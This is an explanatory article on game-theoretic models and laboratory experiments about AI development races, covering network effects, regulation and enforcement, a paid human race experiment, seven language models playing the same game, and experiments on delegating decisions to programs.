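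This explanation depends on adding up each team's earnings across races. When the researchers divided those earnings by the team's number of links, the benefit of unequal networks mostly disappeared. The result therefore holds if firms copy whoever makes the most money in total, but not if they compare profit per market. The companies building the most capable AI also may not form such a network. Most of them compete directly with all the others, which is closer to the original model.

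Results were more mixed for long races. Unequal links encouraged unsafe work where it benefited the teams, which reduced the need for a regulator to promote risk-taking. But unsafe work sometimes also spread at risk levels where the teams would have been better off working safely.

### A few committed safe teams

Next, the researchers made some teams permanently safe, starting with the best-connected teams, or hubs. In a short race with a setback risk of 0.5, converting the hubs sharply reduced unsafe work among the remaining teams. Converting moderately connected teams afterwards added less, and the effect soon levelled off. At a risk of 0.1, where teams benefit from unsafe work, unsafe work declined more gradually. So a regulator unsure of the risk could start with the hubs and do relatively little harm if the risk turned out to be low.

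In a long race, the whole population usually worked safely if the largest hub, one team in a thousand, always did. This is desirable at a risk of 0.3, but at 0.1 it means a single company causes over-regulation. But in a population where every team interacts with every other, making 10% of teams permanently safe had very little effect on the rest.

In a less encouraging test, described in the supplement in the preprint of *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, the researchers made only a tenth of the hubs permanently safe. They then tried giving these hubs extra speed or so much money that other teams would always imitate them, but both measures helped only slightly. A regulator would therefore have to reach most of the important hubs, and subsidising one or two exemplary companies would probably not be enough.

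The paper also suggests making the network more unequal to reduce the dangers of a race. This is hard to recommend as a policy because it could mean helping a few firms dominate many markets, and Santos himself described AI's tendency towards monopoly as something to control. The researchers say that ways of promoting such inequality would need separate study. Combining pledges or incentives with unequal networks was also still an open problem in Han's 2022 overview.

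### Who would enforce the rules

Competitors can act against each other without waiting for a law, but they have obvious reasons to abuse this power. Han and colleagues mention that a company might slow a rival with a cyberattack just to get ahead. Their model assumes that only safe teams intervene, and only in response to what a rival has done. Competition law is another obstacle. According to *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), leading laboratories worry that working together on safety could attract antitrust scrutiny. Sharing staff with approved rivals, or jointly refusing to deal with others, could look like cartel behavior.

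A regulator avoids some of these problems and can apply the same minimum standards to everyone. The EU AI Act already requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. This resembles starting with the hubs, although the Act selects companies by their models' capabilities rather than their number of competitors. An international regulator would find enforcement harder. Han and colleagues point to treaties on climate change, timber and fisheries, where the member states' independence made compliance difficult to monitor and enforce.

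The institution in the pledge model always punishes a broken pledge, but real regulators may not. In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025), regulators choose whether to enforce the rules, and the model includes incentives for them to do so. Users decide whether to trust an AI system, and in one version they consider the regulators' reputation. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) cites its authors' earlier finding that safe development and effective regulation required this kind of conditional trust. It adds commentators who can investigate both developers and regulators.

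*Trust or Check?* (2026) adds users, whom the original race model left out. They deal with the same developer repeatedly and choose whether to adopt its technology and how often to monitor it. Stronger punishment makes safe development more attractive, while weak enforcement allows unsafe developers to persist or even take over. This agrees with the case for penalties in the dilemma zone. Whether users' trust slows a dangerous race or speeds it up is still an open question, according to *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review of the field.

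## How people and language models behave in the race game

The race models describe what happens after many teams have copied each other's strategies, but they don't show what people do when they first have to choose between safety and speed. Fernández Domingos and Han studied how people make this choice by paying them to play a version of the race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026). Elias Fernández Domingos, of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, has run other experiments with Santos, but Santos did not co-author this paper.

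### A race between strangers

Participants joined online, and 340 finished. Each took the role of a company and played a single race against an anonymous rival. In every round, both players chose "SAFE" or "UNSAFE" at the same time and then saw each other's choice. A safe move advanced a player by 1 step and earned 1 point against a safe rival or 0.6 against an unsafe one. An unsafe move advanced the player by 1.5 steps and earned 2.4 points against a safe rival or 2 against an unsafe one. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player further ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players shared them.

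A winner or tied player, but not a loser, could then lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this setback was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. For example, a winner in the 60% group who had been unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

These payoffs change the thresholds of the 2020 model. Over nine rounds, two players who are always safe earn 50 + 9 × 1 = 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe earn (50 + 9 × 2) × (1 − p_r), or 68 × (1 − p_r). An unsafe player earns 121.6 × (1 − p_r) against a safe one, who gets 5.4. Safety is therefore better for the pair when

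p_r > 1 − 59/68 = 0.13,

and it is risk-dominant when

p_r > 1 − (59 + 5.4)/(68 + 121.6) = 0.66.

The first threshold was 0.33 in the short race of the 2020 model. It is lower here because unsafe play doesn't end the race any sooner, so two unsafe players save only the safety cost of 1 point per round.

| Maximum setback risk | Each of two safe players earns | Each of two unsafe players earns | Zone | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
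|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | Innovation | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | Dilemma | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | Compliance | 56% |

The three groups fall into three different zones. If people settled on the risk-dominant strategy, nearly everyone would play unsafe at 10% and 60% and safe at 90%. But unsafe play was equally common at 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had preregistered this comparison before collecting the data, and had expected people to be safer at 90%.

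The researchers added the 10% group later. In a direct comparison, this group played unsafely more often than the 60% group (p = 0.027) or the 90% group (p = 0.016), although the simple theory implies no difference between 10% and 60%. However, the difference was not significant in regressions that controlled for participants' backgrounds, which varied considerably between groups. For example, 69% of the players analysed in the 10% group were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

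The lack of a difference between the 60% and 90% groups counts against the simple prediction, but it isn't a full test of the theory. Each person played only one race, so nobody could see which strategies did well and copy them. The calculation also covers only players who never change their behaviour, while in this game a tiny lead wins the whole prize. Suppose a player in the 90% group is unsafe once in nine rounds, against a rival who is always safe. The player wins with a setback risk of only 10% and earns about 99 points on average, compared with 59 for staying safe. Some unsafe play therefore makes sense even in the compliance zone.

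### What people responded to

Before the race, participants chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 28 points to a coin toss between 2 and 70. People who accepted riskier gambles were no more likely to play unsafe. Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other explanations in 2,888 decisions that 338 people made from the second round on. They had not preregistered this analysis.

Most clearly, people were more likely to play unsafe after their rival did. In the fullest regression, the coefficient for a rival's previous unsafe move was 0.607 (p = 0.002) for a player who had just played safe and had an average lead. This multiplies the odds of an unsafe move by about 1.8, which would raise a 50% chance of playing unsafe to about 65%. The result gives some support to the conditionally safe strategy in the 2020 model, which copies the rival's previous move.

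The size of this effect is less certain. In the type of regression the researchers preregistered, which gives each pair its own baseline rate of unsafe play, the coefficient was only 0.282 (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore reflect lasting differences between pairs. The researchers also warn that each move depends on everything both players did before, so these figures don't show that one move caused the next.

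The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe play is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players played safe, each extra step of lead reduced the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter (coefficient −0.296, p = 0.048), but this effect was no longer significant when the regression left out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). For players who had just been unsafe, the coefficients add up to about +0.2, so leaders were, if anything, slightly more likely to be unsafe again.

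### A model with four strategies

To explain these results, Fernández Domingos and Han built an evolutionary model with four strategies. Three came from the 2020 model: always safe, always unsafe and conditionally safe. The fourth starts unsafe and then copies the rival. They added it after seeing that many people began unsafely and later responded to their rivals.

If successful strategies spread reliably, the most common strategy in this model is always playing unsafe when the risk of a setback is 10%, starting unsafe and then copying when it is 60%, and conditional safety when it is 90%. Conditional safety does well at high risk partly because a player who loses the race faces no setback. Against a rival who is always unsafe, a conditionally safe player falls half a step behind in the first round and stays there. Over nine rounds this player earns 0.6 + 8 × 2 = 16.6 points, while two players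 who are always unsafe earn 6.8 each at a risk of 90%. In reality, a company that cuts corners could cause an accident even if it loses the race.

This version of the model still implies a sharp fall in unsafe play between 60% and 90%. The researchers had to add a lot of noise to match what people did. They set the rate of random switching at 5% and found the best fit when the intensity of selection (β) was 0.01, compared with 2 in their reference case. At that intensity, a player would copy someone who earned 50 points more only 62% of the time.

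With that much noise, the match is not strong evidence for the four strategies. Each strategy has a mirror image with safe and unsafe swapped, so a population that chose among the four entirely at random would play unsafe 50% of the time at every risk level. People played unsafe 56% to 64% of the time, which is not far from that.

### Seven language models in the same game

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Han and Fernández Domingos, had seven language models each play the two-player race against a copy of itself. Because a model can return a valid move without understanding the game, the researchers also tested the understanding of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that was not one of the seven.

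Qwen recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and always found the right payoff for a single round. But it correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17% of the time. These errors are a good reason to be careful when interpreting a model's moves. The results cover only Qwen, so it is unclear whether the other seven models, some of which are much more capable, had the same trouble.

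The seven models differed widely in how they played. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano played unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33% and GPT-5.4-nano 54%, close to the human figure of 56%. The three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%. The models also responded differently to the setback risk. Pham and colleagues report the share of unsafe moves at each risk level for five of the models, and the table compares these shares with people's choices from the second round on.

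| | 10% risk | 60% risk | 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

Claude Opus 5 almost always played unsafe at 10% risk and almost never did at 90%. Its overall unsafe rate of 33% suggests that it also played safe at 60%. If so, it made the choice that earns a pair the most at every risk level. The four-strategy model with little noise implies a switch to safe play at a higher risk, with unsafe play 99% of the time at 10% risk, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%.

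People played in much more varied ways than any single model. The researchers grouped similar sequences of moves into eleven patterns. All eleven occurred among people, while every race by Opus 5 fell into two. This is not very surprising, since a model that plays 60 times is more like one person playing repeatedly than 60 different people.

Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players, using two of the language models. In the 2020 model, extra competitors enlarge the dilemma zone. GPT-5-nano played unsafe 16% of the time with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five, while GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. These races don't isolate the effect of competition, because adding players also changed the payoffs and made the instructions longer.

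The researchers point out that these results don't measure how safe the models are. An unsafe move in this game endangers only the player's own earnings, and when the maximum risk is 10%, two unsafe players earn more than two safe ones. GPT-5-nano's low rate of unsafe moves could reflect caution, a failure to work out the payoffs or a reaction to the word "unsafe".

The results also depended heavily on the instructions. Telling a model that its company's executive liked risk, rather than that the executive avoided it, raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points. Qwen never played unsafe when the researchers described the game as a technology race, but did so up to about a third of the time when they gave the same rules with a different story. When they replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q, changing the story affected Qwen's moves only if P meant safe.

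### Handing decisions to a program

Santos also co-wrote two experimental studies on the related question of whether people cooperate more when a program acts for them. Both used the collective-risk dilemma, which is not a race game. Each member of a group starts with 40 units of money and can pay some into a common fund in each of ten rounds. Members keep what they have left if the fund reaches a target, but risk losing it if the fund falls short.

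In the first experiment, Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) put people in groups of six that had to raise 120 units or face a 90% risk of loss (*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*). Members could pay 0, 2 or 4 units per round, and the group would reach the target if everyone paid 2 each round. Some participants made their own decisions. Others chose one of five ready-made programs, or set up a program that responded to what the rest of the group paid.

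Eight of the 12 groups that played for themselves met the target, compared with 13 of the 15 that chose a program and 7 of the 8 that set one up. The researchers suggest that a program commits people to a plan, which stops them from giving up when others pay too little. But the difference could easily be luck, since a gap at least this large in favour of delegation would appear about one time in six even if delegation had no effect. Most participants said afterwards that they would prefer to play for themselves.

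Programs helped less when they played alongside people. Of the 16 groups with three people and three programs, 11 succeeded, about the same rate as for groups of people alone. The groups that failed included only 15 people, 80% of whom thought that the humans had contributed more, although the programs had contributed slightly more.

The second experiment was larger and less favourable to delegation. In *Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision*, Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2025) recruited 460 people in 115 groups of four. The target was 80 units, and the risk of loss was 50%. Some groups could pay 0, 2 or 4 units per round, while others could pay any whole number from 0 to 4. Participants then played a surprise second game with the same group, and those who used programs could change them.

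With three possible payments, groups that delegated paid in more, but they weren't significantly more successful. With five, only about half of the delegating groups reached the target, compared with 91% of those that played for themselves. Across both versions of the first game, 42 of 71 delegating groups succeeded, compared with 37 of the 44 others. People often set their programs to reach roughly the right total, but missed it because they couldn't adjust the programs during the game.

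Delegation seemed more useful after a failure. People whose program had been in an unsuccessful group raised their contributions in the second game. Among groups whose members played for themselves, those that had failed contributed less in the second game than those that had succeeded, though only seven had failed. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people who delegate may see a low contribution as a mistake rather than a betrayal.

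These experiments are relevant to Santos's question in the 45° interview about what character to give an artificial agent. They are less informative about a race, because group members succeed or fail together and nobody wins a prize by getting ahead. The second experiment does suggest a drawback of binding commitments. A company that fixed its plans in advance might avoid retaliating against a careless rival, but it would find it harder to correct a mistake.

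### From the laboratory to AI companies

In the race experiment, the researchers knew the payoffs and could change the risk, so the experiment is a useful check on the models' assumptions about how people behave. It can't show how likely a real AI project is to suffer a setback or how much time a company saves by skipping safety work, and the case for regulation in the 2020 model depends on both.

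The experiment also doesn't show that competition makes people careless. Every participant had a rival and could win the same prize, so there is no group without competition to compare them with. Having people play alone, or varying the size of the prize, would test this more directly.

Participants also had much less at stake than an AI company does. They could win a few pounds, and a setback took away only what they had earned in the race. They saw their exact setback risk on screen in every round, whereas a company has to estimate its risk, and its staff may disagree about it. A company also has investors and lawyers, and a reputation to protect, and its mistakes can hurt people outside the race. Those pressures could make it more or less careful than a participant.

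Laboratory games may be more useful for comparing rules. Fernández Domingos and Han propose adding monitoring, liability or binding commitments to the race. Researchers could, for example, let players sign a safety pledge before they start and test the pledge model's assumption that those who sign play unsafe against a rival who refuses.
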